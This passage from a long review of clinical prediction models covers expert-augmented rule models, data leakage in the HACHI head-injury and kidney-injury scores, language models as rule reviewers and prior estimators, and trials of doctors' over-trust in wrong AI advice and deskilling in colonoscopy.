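The clinicians' answers showed which rules to investigate but did not reveal the cause. Gennatas and colleagues credit Rich Caruana and Sarah Tan, who had already noticed the missing-value problem in their own work. The database's maintainers had also briefly mentioned the coding of coma scores. Finding such faults evidently takes people who know how a hospital's records are made, as well as people who know medicine.

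#### Errors by the clinicians

Two of the disputed rules covered patients with a median age of about 81 who were alert and had no other serious warning signs. The clinicians ranked these patients' risk 44 and 48 places too high. Gennatas and colleagues conclude that being over 80 doesn't by itself mean a high risk of death in intensive care, and they suggest studying whether doctors' pessimism affects treatment.

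These rules are weak evidence on that important question. The median oxygen ratio in both groups was 332.6, the value used to fill in missing measurements, so many of these patients had probably never had their ratio measured. If so, most of them had no breathing tube, which the clinicians could not tell from the screen. The model also predicted only deaths in hospital, so a patient who died a week after discharge counted as a survivor.

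The evidence on urea and bilirubin is stronger. These substances build up in the blood when the kidneys or liver fail, and other studies had already linked high levels to death. The clinicians seem to have given them too little weight.

### Dropping the disputed rules

Gennatas and colleagues next tested whether the model improved without the disputed rules. They grouped the rules by the size of the disagreement, ignoring its direction, and removed the most disputed groups first. They tested the model on three sets of patients: those held back from the original data, the same hospital's patients from 2001 to 2008 after the maintainers had recoded many variables, and new patients from 2008 to 2012.

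Removing rules made predictions worse on the original data, but removing the most disputed rules improved predictions on the recoded data and the new patients. When only the 53 rules with the most agreement remained, performance fell again because the model had become too simple.

The improvement on recoded data is the most informative result. The patients and their outcomes were the same, but the database described them differently, so the disputed rules must have depended partly on quirks of the original records. Clinicians' judgements did not depend on those quirks, so they helped the model most when the records changed. They gave no such benefit when the researchers both trained and tested the model on the newer release.

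Without the most disputed rules, the model also needed fewer training patients to reach its best performance, about 400 instead of the roughly 800 it needed with the full set of rules.

If builders test a model on patients held back from their own data, those patients' records will contain the same faults as the training data, and a model that ignores the clinicians will score better. Gennatas and colleagues say builders need a separate set of patients, ideally from another hospital, to decide how many rules to drop, and a further set for the final test. All of the study's data came from one hospital, so its results show that dropping some rules can help but not how many another hospital should drop.

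### When to blame the data and when to blame the expert

Removing every disputed rule assumes that each disagreement comes from a fault in the data. This removes the rules that depended on breathing tubes, but also the rules about urea and bilirubin, where the clinicians were probably wrong.

A gentler version of the method keeps all the rules but shrinks the weights of the disputed ones. In its simplest form, the penalty is the size of the disagreement score divided by the standard deviation of the clinicians' answers, a measure of how much they differed. For a score of −40, the penalty is 100 if the standard deviation is 0.4 and 40 if it is 1.0. This gives clinicians more influence when they agree with each other, which makes sense if their mistakes are independent. But if they all learned the same mistake at medical school, the rules they misjudge because of it would get the heaviest penalties.

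The builder must also choose how strongly to apply these penalties overall. At one extreme the clinicians' judgments have no effect on the model, and at the other the model keeps only rules on which those judgments match the data perfectly. Sirocchi, Bogliolo and Montagna (2024), in *Medical-informed machine learning*, identify how to weigh medical knowledge against data as one of two main challenges for such hybrid models.

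No single setting can be right for every rule, so investigating the largest disagreements one at a time makes more sense. The problem is probably in the data if a disagreement disappears once researchers account for a missing fact, as happened when they separated patients with and without breathing tubes. If the pattern persists among patients at other hospitals and independent studies support it, the clinicians should probably change their minds.

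Sometimes a clinician's judgment and a machine-found rule are both right because they concern different risks. Asthma patients with pneumonia may have a low risk of death under the care they usually receive and a high risk without it. A hospital needs the first figure to forecast its death rate, while a doctor needs the second to decide whether to send a patient home. The asthma rule was dangerous because the researchers intended to use it for the doctor's decision.

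### A test in children's intensive care

Digitale, Franzon and colleagues (2025), in *Expert-augmented machine learning for predicting extubation readiness*, applied the method to children on ventilators. Their model predicts whether a child will successfully come off the ventilator 12 hours later. They trained it at one intensive care unit and also tested it at another in the same health system. Twenty-five doctors, nurses and respiratory therapists judged 46 rules, which typically took about 20 minutes.

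| Rules in the model | AUC, first unit | AUC, second unit |
|---|---|---|
| All 46 | 0.817 | 0.791 |
| Without the most disputed rule | 0.814 | 0.797 |
| Without the 3 most disputed | 0.814 | 0.799 |
| Without the 11 most disputed | 0.808 | 0.796 |

The pattern resembles the earlier one, with a small loss at the original unit and a small gain elsewhere. Digitale and colleagues say the differences are unlikely to matter to patients. Some of the gain may not come from the experts. The researchers used a different form of regression when they refitted the model with the experts' judgements, and they did not compare it with a model refitted in the same way without those judgements.

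Most of the gain at the second unit came from removing a single rule, about children who had been on a ventilator for only 12 hours. In the training data, none of these children came off it successfully in the next 12 hours, but the experts ranked their chances among the best. Digitale and colleagues suspect that the experts misread the question and imagined children who were already well enough to have the breathing tube removed.

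Yet the rule was unreliable. Among other patients at the first unit, 20% of such children came off the ventilator successfully, and at the second unit 40% did. The experts may have been right to reject the rule, but for the wrong reason. A disagreement score can't distinguish this from good judgement, so it helps to ask experts for their reasons.

The model is also limited because it counts a child as unsuccessful if nobody tried to remove the tube, so it mostly predicts when doctors will choose to try. The researchers found no major faults in the data but have not yet tested the model on the ward.

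### Letting experts rewrite the rules

Rating a rule doesn't let a clinician say how to improve it. Witschel, Laurenzi and colleagues (2023), in *An Early Warning System that combines Machine Learning and a Rule-Based Approach*, let experts change the rules as well. They used symptom diaries from 266 cancer patients to predict unplanned visits to a doctor or hospital.

A medical expert first wrote some rules unaided, but none matched any situation that led to an unplanned visit. The algorithm then proposed its own rules. Two experts reviewed the best 12, accepting three, rejecting three and changing six. One rule predicted a visit when a patient's diagnosis mentioned a "clip marker" and the patient felt somewhat unwell. The experts recognised the marker as a sign of chemotherapy before breast surgery, and this chemotherapy makes most patients feel worse. They advised a warning only if the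 patient had been getting worse for several days and had nausea or fatigue. For four other rules, they thought the patient needed something other than a visit, such as more pain relief.

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Augmented Prediction of Circulatory and Respiratory Instability*, had experts both rate and rewrite the rules of a warning system for adult intensive care. The team included staff of Mindray, which makes patient monitors. An algorithm extracted 3,198 rules from the vital signs of patients in Guangzhou, and LASSO reduced them to 389. Three clinicians scored how plausible each rule was. The team dropped a rule for implausibility only if the clinicians gave it the lowest score and it was also among the least accurate third, so that accurate rules were not lost just because they surprised doctors. It also removed rules in which the same vital sign was both rising and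 falling. Fifteen experts then studied the alerts from the remaining 180 rules and changed the rules' conditions by majority vote.

The team tested the experts' version on patients from the Boston database. More than 70% of its alerts were correct, but it caught only 1,045 of 2,529 emergencies. The original model, with its alarm threshold tuned to balance missed emergencies against false alarms, caught 1,109 and typically gave 40 minutes' warning instead of 20, but it was worse at avoiding false alarms. Wang and colleagues suggest that the experts' caution may explain why their version missed so many emergencies. Clinical experts had also helped decide which events counted as emergencies, so the reference standard was not fully independent of clinical opinion.

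### Language models as reviewers

Some developers now have a language model review the rules. In *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (2026), a "Clinical Plausibility Agent" accepts or rejects each rule after a statistical check. It receives the rule and summary figures, but no data on individual patients.

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, tested how well a language model can do a similar job. They trained models to predict outcomes after a stroke and planted one flaw in each of 24 copies. In some copies they reversed an established risk factor, an error much like the asthma one. GPT-6 Astra, which could only request predictions, found the flaw in 69 of 72 attempts. A simple script written for the purpose found all 24 flaws.

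GPT-6 Astra also reported many other problems. Of the reports the researchers could check, 60% failed their test, and most of those that failed described real but very small effects. It was much worse at recognising new medical knowledge. Of 601 unexpected relationships it found in the unaltered models, only 11% held in later patients, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs.

Liu and Yang planted their flaws in the models' output, so the patients' records contained no cause to discover. The test doesn't show whether a language model could have traced the low coma scores to breathing tubes. Gennatas and colleagues needed a later release of the database and an answer from its maintainers to make that connection.

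## HACHI: clinicians and a language model build a risk score together

The intensive care algorithm could combine only the 17 facts it received about each patient. Clinicians record much of what they notice in free-text notes, and a team that wants to use these notes must first decide what to look for. Smoking alone could become several questions, such as whether the patient smokes now, used to smoke or is trying to stop. In *Human-AI co-design for clinical prediction models*, Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) had a language model search for useful questions and had clinicians review what it found. They tried this method, called HACHI (Human+Agent Co-design for Healthcare Instruments), on head injuries in children and kidney injury after surgery.

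### How the program finds its questions

HACHI produces a short list of yes/no questions, each with a weight. To score a patient, it adds up the weights of the "yes" answers and converts the total into a probability, as BAIT does.

The language model first reads each patient's notes and lists short phrases that describe the patient, such as "neck pain". A regression finds the phrases most closely associated with the outcome. The model uses these phrases and its general medical knowledge to write a first set of questions, such as "Does the note mention the patient having altered mental status?" It then answers the questions for every patient, and a second regression sets each question's weight.

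Next, the program tries to replace the questions one at a time. It removes one, looks for phrases that help explain the remaining questions' errors, and has the model propose replacements. The model answers each proposed question for every patient. The program keeps the best replacement if it gives a higher AUC than the old question on patients set aside for this comparison. The standard instructions rule out some bad questions in advance, including any whose answer would be "yes" for almost every patient and any with vague words like "difficulty", which could be physical or financial.

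Clinicians and data scientists review the results at the end of each round. They can see the questions, the model's answers for individual patients, and the patients for whom the prediction was wrong on a web page. They then change the instructions, the data or the rule for selecting questions, and the program starts again. Each review took one to two hours.

### The head injury score

For the first test, an emergency paediatrician, a clinical data analyst and three data scientists wanted five questions that would predict which children had a traumatic brain injury. They used the notes of 400 children with a diagnosed injury and 400 without one, all seen between 2014 and 2024 at the Oakland and Mission Bay campuses of one children's hospital.

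| Round | AUC | What the team noticed | What it changed for the next round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | "Brain bleed" gave away the diagnosis, and another question measured how doctors write notes | Removed children whose diagnosis or scan result was already known, and reworded the questions |
| 2 | 0.90 | A normal coma score raised the predicted risk | Required each weight to have the expected sign |
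| 3 | 0.90 | The AUC was 0.93 in Oakland but only 0.71 at Mission Bay | Gave the two campuses equal weight |
| 4 | 0.91 | The AUC was 0.93 in Oakland and 0.86 at Mission Bay | |

#### Why 0.92 was too good

The first AUC surprised the team. One of the five questions was whether the note mentioned a brain bleed. Doctors usually learn this only from the scan, and the score was supposed to help them decide whether to do that scan. This is data leakage, in which a model learns from information that won't be available when it makes a prediction.

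An invented example shows how leakage raises the AUC. Suppose a score ranks an injured child above an uninjured one in 80% of pairs, which is an AUC of 0.80. If the notes of half the injured children mention a bleed that a scan has already found, the score will rank those children above every uninjured child. It will then be right in 100% of their pairs and 80% of the rest, so the AUC will rise to 0.90. In the emergency department, before any scan, the AUC will still be 0.80.

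The team had tried to prevent this by using only the history and examination from doctors' notes, and other notes only if they were timestamped before the scan. But half of the patients whose notes caused the problem had come from another emergency department that had already diagnosed or scanned them. Others had scan results in their notes despite the early timestamps, perhaps because staff open a note when the child arrives and finish it later. Removing these patients left 304 of the 400 injured children.

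On the remaining patients, the AUC of the first score fell from 0.92 to 0.88, while the second score reached 0.90. The second score was therefore better, although its AUC was lower than the 0.92 originally reported for the first. The preprint by Feng and colleagues, posted in January 2026, gave only the 0.92 and the 0.90, so readers could not verify the improvement. The published version added the 0.88.

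Leakage is common in clinical prediction. *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* describes models that predict events during a hospital stay from diagnostic codes that staff finalise only after discharge. One such code is brain death, which reveals that the patient died. *Label leakage unmasked* describes autism screening models that use a questionnaire's answers to predict a label derived from the same questionnaire, so they only reconstruct its scoring rule. The review *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* adds two less visible sources of leakage: choosing the predictors before setting the test patients aside, and having records from the same person in both the training and the test data.

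A statistical test can't catch this fault, because a leaked fact predicts the outcome extremely well. A check for medical plausibility might miss it too, since a brain bleed is obviously relevant to brain injury. The team caught it because its members knew *when* a doctor finds out about a bleed. In *More Than "Means to an End"*, Sivaraman, Vossler and colleagues (2026), who include members of the HACHI team, think the team might have caught it even earlier if everyone could have seen the timing of the notes during data extraction.

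#### Note-writing and a weight with the wrong sign

Another question in the first round was whether the note mentioned a Glasgow Coma Scale score at all. Doctors may be more likely to write the score down when they are worried, so the answer could predict injury without describing the child's condition. The team told the model to begin each question with "Does the note mention the patient having", so that the questions would be about the patient.

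This only partly solved the problem. A "no" can still mean either that the child doesn't have the sign or that nobody wrote about it. In the second round, a normal coma score in a child aged two or over *raised* the predicted risk, with a weight of 1.50, possibly because answers to the question still partly depended on whether a score had been recorded.

The data scientists responded by accepting a question only if its weight had the sign that the language model predicted from medical knowledge. This is quick, but it discards surprising patterns without anyone investigating their cause. The disagreement score in expert-augmented machine learning was meant to prompt that investigation. If a fault in the records caused the surprising pattern, that fault may also distort the remaining questions.

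Feng and colleagues considered the third-round questions clinically reasonable. One was about a history of mild traumatic brain injury, which is rather close to the diagnosis itself, and it no longer appeared in the fourth round.

#### Two campuses

The third score worked much better in Oakland, which supplied three-quarters of the patients, than at Mission Bay. Its most important question was whether the child had lost consciousness. The answer separated injured from uninjured children well in Oakland but not at Mission Bay. Oakland is a trauma centre that receives more severely injured children, while Mission Bay sees a broader mix.

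The team reweighted the data so that both campuses counted equally. In the new score, a loss of consciousness multiplied the odds of injury by about 5, down from 77. The AUC at Mission Bay rose to 0.80 according to the preprint and 0.86 in the published paper, which doesn't explain the difference. Sivaraman and colleagues describe the reweighting as a choice based on values, which no automated system would have made. The AUC in Oakland stayed at 0.93, which made the choice easy. If it had fallen, someone would have had to decide how much accuracy to give up for children in Oakland to improve it for those at Mission Bay.

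These campus figures probably rest on few children. The reported percentages are consistent with a test set of 138 injured and 187 uninjured children. If a quarter of them came from Mission Bay, its figures rest on about 80 children. Both campuses also contributed to the training data, so neither result is an external validation.

#### What the team learned

The final questions ask about loss of consciousness, altered mental status, headache, head trauma and a normal gait. The score is for children with head injuries, and 95% of the answers to the head trauma question were "yes", so the question seems useless and almost broke the program's rule. The team looked at the remaining 5% and found children without a reliable history, such as an abandoned child who might have had an injury that nobody saw.

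Feng and colleagues call this process reciprocal learning, and it resembles co-learning. The clinicians' objections changed the instructions and the data, though not the language model itself, and the team learned something about its patients from the results. But the evidence that the people learned is anecdotal, since nobody tested whether the paediatrician judged head injuries better afterwards.

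### The comparison with PECARN

PECARN, the existing rule, had an AUC of 0.75 when the language model answered its questions from the same notes, compared with 0.91 for HACHI. The comparison favours HACHI in several ways. Doctors are supposed to answer PECARN's questions at the bedside, where they can ask whether the child has vomited, but a note may not mention it. HACHI also chose its questions using these notes. Finally, PECARN predicts injuries that lead to death, surgery or a long hospital stay, while HACHI predicted a diagnostic code.

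The two tools also have different purposes. PECARN's designers wanted to miss almost no injured children, and the rule's sensitivity in the 2024 test was nearly 99%, but Feng and colleagues compared the tools at a sensitivity of about 90%. In a test set of the size above, their percentages mean that HACHI's final score missed 13 of the 138 injured children and raised 36 false alarms, while PECARN missed eight and raised 83. HACHI would have spared many more uninjured children a scan, but a doctor who wants to send a child home safely needs to know how it does at 99% sensitivity. The specificity estimates are also imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of 55% to 88% for HACHI and 0 to 61% for PECARN.

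Feng and colleagues also wanted to know whether several rounds of review were better than asking an expert once. They used OpenEvidence, a program that searches the medical literature, in place of an expert to suggest risk factors. A score built from its list had an AUC of 0.85. The preprint gives 0.88 for a list that also included factors PECARN's designers had once considered. HACHI's lead over this stronger list was only 0.03, which is too little to settle the question with so few patients. The team could also see results on the test patients after each round, so its later changes were partly a response to those patients.

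Even if the ranking is good, the team would have to recalibrate the score's probabilities before a doctor could act on a fixed level of risk. Half of the original sample had a brain injury, a far higher share than in a real emergency department. If one child in 20 there has the injury, a predicted risk of 50% corresponds to an actual risk of 5%, and a predicted 80% to about 17%.

### Kidney injury after surgery

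The second test used notes that anaesthesiologists had written before general surgery. The team, which included one anaesthesiologist, wanted ten questions whose answers would predict which patients would develop acute kidney injury within a week. It had notes for 800 patients who developed the injury and 800 who didn't, and later tested the scores on patients from April to December 2024.

| | AUC, 2016 to March 2024 | AUC, April to December 2024 |
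|---|---|---|
| HACHI, round 1 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| HACHI, round 2 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| HACHI, round 3 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Existing kidney risk score | 0.64 to 0.66 | 0.67 |
| One round of brainstorming (30 questions) | 0.70 | 0.67 |

In the first round, every question was about the patient's health, although the type of operation often matters more. The team told the model to consider surgery too, and the anaesthesiologist suggested factors such as the length of the operation. The next score included exploratory abdominal surgery, which raised the risk, and minimally invasive surgery, which lowered it. This change produced by far the largest gain in either test. But the standard instructions had limited the model to patients' characteristics, so the clinicians were partly fixing a mistake in the instructions.

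The team then worried that two clinicians might answer a vague question differently, so it had the model add examples. "Tachycardia", for instance, became a heart rate above 100 or palpitations. Feng and colleagues credit this precision for the rise in AUC from 0.70 to 0.73, but among the later patients the AUC fell from 0.77 to 0.76. More precise questions are still worth having for consistency. The anaesthesiologist also suspected that patients' regular medicines would help predict kidney injury, but none of the final ten questions is mainly about a medicine.

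The best evidence for HACHI comes from the later patients, because no data from their period was used to build the scores. HACHI's lead over the brainstormed list was also larger among them. The score is still weak in practice. In the first period, with the cut-off set to catch 92% of kidney injuries, it cleared only 31% of the patients who stayed well, compared with 27% for the brainstormed list at almost the same sensitivity.

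All the patients and both teams came from one institution. Feng and colleagues don't know whether other clinicians would have noticed the same faults, and they provide a checklist of common ones to help. UCSF's announcement of the published paper, *How new AI framework can help doctors build better tools* (2026), describes testing the scores in clinical settings as still a plan. It also reports that the clinicians spent under eight hours giving feedback, for work that often takes months. Reducing the time could be valuable even if HACHI's scores are no more accurate than hand-built ones.

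### Leaving the clinicians out

Some researchers have tried to save even those eight hours. *Agent-Based Feature Generation from Clinical Notes for Outcome Prediction* (Wang, Vallon and colleagues, 2025) describes SNOW, a Stanford system in which several language-model agents propose predictors, extract them from notes and check each other's work. SNOW predicted the return of prostate cancer with an AUC of 0.76, compared with 0.77 for predictors that oncologists and data scientists had taken a year to define and extract. A simpler method, in which clinicians guided a language model, reached 0.73.

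The Stanford team concluded that SNOW had matched the experts. But the cancer returned in only 11 of the study's 147 patients, so each of those 11 accounts for about a tenth of the AUC, and the study could easily have missed a real difference between the methods. Clinicians also played some part in SNOW. *Scaling Clinician-Grade Feature Generation from Clinical Notes with Multi-Agent Language Models*, a revised version of the paper, describes the experts' manual work as the blueprint for the automated system.

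*Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* uses a more cautious design. The language model can only suggest rules of a few permitted kinds, and statistical criteria determine which ones are kept. This protects against rules that sound right but have no predictive value. It offers little protection against leaked facts like "brain bleed", which would easily pass the statistical test.

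### Language models in place of experts

HACHI takes its weights from patients' records. A builder without such records needs someone to estimate the numbers, as the Dutch cancer specialists did. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, tested whether language models could make such estimates. They asked 11 models 400 questions about population statistics, such as the share of Americans who had smoked at least 100 cigarettes in their lives. Each model gave an estimate and a range meant to contain the true value 95% of the time.

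The ranges contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and its settings. The models also did poorly on some health questions. For percentages from an American health survey, their median estimate was 18%, while the median true value was 40%. Longer reasoning did not consistently improve the estimates, and access to web search made them worse overall in a small trial. Larger models did better than smaller ones, so newer models may be more accurate, but even the best models tested were highly overconfident.

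This overconfidence would cause lasting errors in a model that combines estimates with data. An estimate with too narrow a range would carry as much weight as data from many patients, so the real data would correct it only slowly.

Hobor and colleagues could largely correct the ranges by first checking each model on questions with known answers. Suppose that for 95% of those questions the error was no more than three times the width of the stated range. A new estimate of 20% with a range of 18% to 22%, which is four points wide, would then get a range of 8% to 32%. The correction works only if the known questions resemble the new ones, and a rare disease may have few known answers.

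Nafar and colleagues had language models fill in the tables of published Bayesian networks, and avoided the problem by choosing the weight of the estimates themselves. They also tested the method on nine real datasets, only some of them medical. With ten training cases, adding the model's estimates raised the average score for correct classification from 0.63 to 0.70, where 1 is perfect. With all the training data, it rose only from 0.71 to 0.72, which could be due to chance. *How many patients could we save with LLM priors?* (2025) reports that starting estimates from a language model led to better predictions of side effects in trials with several hospitals than estimates based on earlier trials did.

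Several simulated experts are not necessarily better than one. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) compared panels of simulated experts with human panels on questions about cyberattacks. The two mostly agreed on probabilities, though on one task the simulated panels put the chance of success at 51 to 61% and the humans at 30 to 39%. They diverged on counts, such as the number of attackers. The study tested agreement with people, so it doesn't show who was right. Simulated experts that all run on the same language model will probably share its mistakes.

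#### Drawing the arrows

Language models may be more useful for choosing a network's arrows, because data alone can produce absurd ones. *Can LLMs Assist Expert Elicitation for Probabilistic Causal Modeling?* (Shaposhnyk, Zahorska and Yanushkevich, 2025) used data on the sleep and habits of 400 people. A statistical method drew arrows from occupation to age and gender, which would mean that a person's job affects both. The researchers then had one language model propose arrows and another review them, and the second accepted 10 of the 12. It also named possible confounders missing from the data, such as depression and income, which could affect both a predictor and the outcome and so make their relation misleading.

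The models also suggested arrows running both ways, for example between stress and sleep. A Bayesian network can't contain such loops, so the researchers had to choose a direction themselves. They also warn that language models may suggest relations that don't exist. They cite the new network's more confident predictions as an advantage over the other networks, but this is weak evidence because confident predictions can be wrong.

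*ProbMedTOD* (2026) goes further and uses a small language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, to build a whole network of symptoms, diseases and tests, which guides a program that asks patients about their medical history. The network covers only a fixed list of diseases, the same limit that made the Leeds program fail on patients whose conditions its builders had left out.

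## Doctors who follow wrong advice: experiments on over-trust and loss of skill

The HACHI team noticed that "brain bleed" revealed the diagnosis, and corrected the score before any doctor relied on it. When builders miss a fault like this, the doctor who reads the advice is the last person who can catch it. Several research groups have deliberately given doctors wrong advice to test how well they catch it.

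*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the best-known of these experiments, a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category on the standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The suggestions supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten were all correct, so that the radiologists would trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

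| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience protected the radiologists only partly, since even the most experienced got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. The gap between the columns somewhat overstates the harm from wrong suggestions, because it also includes the benefit of correct ones. The system was also wrong in 12 of 40 cases, which is far worse than systems in clinical use.

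### Errors planted in ChatGPT's advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi, Ali and colleagues, reports a trial held in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 doctors who took part had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate a language model's output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Half of the doctors could consult ChatGPT-4o's unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had put serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

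ChatGPT was optional, and the doctors could also consult their usual sources. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in both groups used it. Three physicians who did not know which group a doctor belonged to scored the answers, giving credit for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
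|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because only three of the second group's six cases contained a planted error. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the unadjusted gap of about 14 points in correct diagnoses across all six cases implies a gap of about 29 points on the cases with errors.

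Wrong advice still misled doctors who had taken the course. The course may have helped, but the trial had no untrained doctors for comparison. It also had no group without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether wrong advice is worse than no advice.

Other studies suggest that it is. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong advice lowered accuracy well below its unaided level. Sánchez describes a 2026 eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 sets of mammograms with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The AI had failed to mark these cancers rather than given a wrong answer, and the readers seem to have taken the missing mark as reassurance.

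The researchers had included unusually many AI errors in the test, so we can learn little from these figures about how often over-trust harms patients. That depends on how often the system is wrong, and the evidence from real screening is more encouraging. In a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported or standard reading, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. Cancers diagnosed between screening rounds were no more common in the AI group (1.55 per 1,000, compared with 1.76). If radiologists had often overlooked cancers because the AI missed them, that rate should have been higher with AI.

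### Why wrong advice convinces doctors

One likely reason is that people search less when a machine is searching too. In the eye-tracking study, the readers' gaze changed only when the prompts were wrong. Another study found that during colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel, doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when AI was marking possible growths.

People also defer to a system more as its advice becomes harder to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. A radiologist can inspect a marked spot on a mammogram in seconds, but checking a diagnosis takes much of the same reasoning as making one. The paper reports that non-specialists and junior trainees accept wrong output more often than others do.

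The form of the advice seems to matter as well. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups and gave them 20 cases with scans. One group worked unaided, and the other three each saw GPT-4's advice in a different form. The researchers left GPT-4's own mistakes in the advice and added none.

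| Form of advice | GPT-4's diagnosis correct | Radiologists' gain over the unaided group | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 25% to 31% |
| Five diagnoses, most likely first | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points | 63% to 80% |
| One diagnosis, with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Most strikingly, radiologists often followed the list when its first diagnosis was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so doctors stop thinking about what it leaves out. But in three of the seven cases where GPT-4's first diagnosis was wrong, the right one was further down the list. Anchoring, the habit of staying close to the first answer one sees, probably explains those three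 cases better.

Spitzer and colleagues also conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors catch the model's mistakes, but their figures support this only in comparison with the list. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed about as many wrong diagnoses as those who saw a diagnosis with almost no explanation. Some of the benefit of the reasoning came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right more often when it had to reason in steps. In cases where all three forms of advice were right or all three were wrong, the reasoning brought no significant benefit. The percentages for wrong diagnoses also rest on only four to seven cases for each form of advice.

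Sánchez found no study that directly tested whether language models mislead doctors by writing so fluently, though many people worry about this and it is plausible. In the radiology experiment, it made little difference whether GPT-4's explanation was right or wrong, which suggests that the radiologists were mostly responding to the diagnosis. In an older experiment, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they were told it came from a human expert or an AI system. So much of this over-trust may be ordinary deference to a colleague's opinion.

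Time pressure may also lead doctors to over-trust advice. The doctors in Pakistan had an average of twelve and a half minutes per case. *Trust or Verify?*, the trial's protocol, also mentions other possible causes: overconfidence in technology, a weaker sense of personal responsibility, and leaving the thinking to the machine. The trial did not vary any of these factors, so it can't separate their effects. The radiologists in Spitzer's experiment had no time limit and still followed wrong lists, so doctors can over-trust advice without being rushed.

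Most of this evidence comes from written cases or test sets, where mistakes harm nobody. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients, in which the researchers checked whether doctors had copied a chatbot's assessments. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't, and the two groups' diagnoses, tests and treatments did not differ significantly. These results are good evidence that the doctors did not copy the assessments wholesale, but the researchers planted no errors in the chatbot's output, so the trial doesn't show how doctors would have handled a wrong assessment.

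### Colonoscopy in Poland before and after AI

Doctors who use AI every day might also become worse at working without it. Colonoscopy is a good place to look for this because hospitals record the share of examinations in which doctors find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. AI software highlights suspicious areas on the screen during the examination. In a randomised trial of 685 patients, it raised that share from 40.4% to 54.8%.

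Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced such software. They compared examinations done *without* AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Nineteen experienced doctors performed the 1,443 examinations. They found an adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the software was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

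If AI caused the fall, in about six of every 100 unaided examinations the doctors missed adenomas they would have found a few months earlier. But the study was not randomised, and some other change between the two periods may explain the fall. The later patients may have been healthier, for example, or a heavier workload may have left less time for each examination.

HMP Global Learning Network's *AI Exposure May Reduce Polyp Detection Skills* reports the researchers' analysis adjusted for patients' age and sex. The odds of finding an adenoma were 3.6 times as high in patients aged 60 or over as in younger ones, and 1.8 times as high in men as in women. In this analysis, the odds after AI's arrival were 0.69 times what they had been before, so a shift towards younger patients alone can't explain the result.

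The reason for the examination can affect the detection rate just as much. In a Norwegian study, doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 56% of patients having a check-up after an earlier polyp or cancer, but in only 30% of those who came because of symptoms. If a hospital sent more of its check-up patients to rooms with AI, its detection rate without AI would fall even if its doctors were as skilled as ever. Seasonal changes could also contribute, since the comparison covered only three months before and three months after AI was introduced.

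### Follow-ups and gains in skill

That Norwegian study comes closest to a follow-up. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors at three clinics through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

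| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Some of the improvement seems to remain in the last column, but it disappeared when the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each examination. The three inexperienced doctors with the lowest rates before AI each did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, which raised the group's average. Much as in Leeds, the doctors kept little of the benefit without the computer. Neither group became significantly worse.

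The Polish and Norwegian results may both be right. The Polish doctors were switching between examinations with and without AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once the AI is gone. The Norwegian results make a lasting loss as large as the Polish one unlikely. The confidence intervals for the odds after AI were 0.76 to 1.12 times the original for experienced doctors and 0.79 to 1.34 for inexperienced ones, and both exclude the Polish figure of 0.69. However, AI had not improved the experienced Norwegians' results, so they may have paid it little attention and never come to depend on it. The result for the inexperienced doctors also rests mostly on the four who did more than 25 examinations in the last phase.

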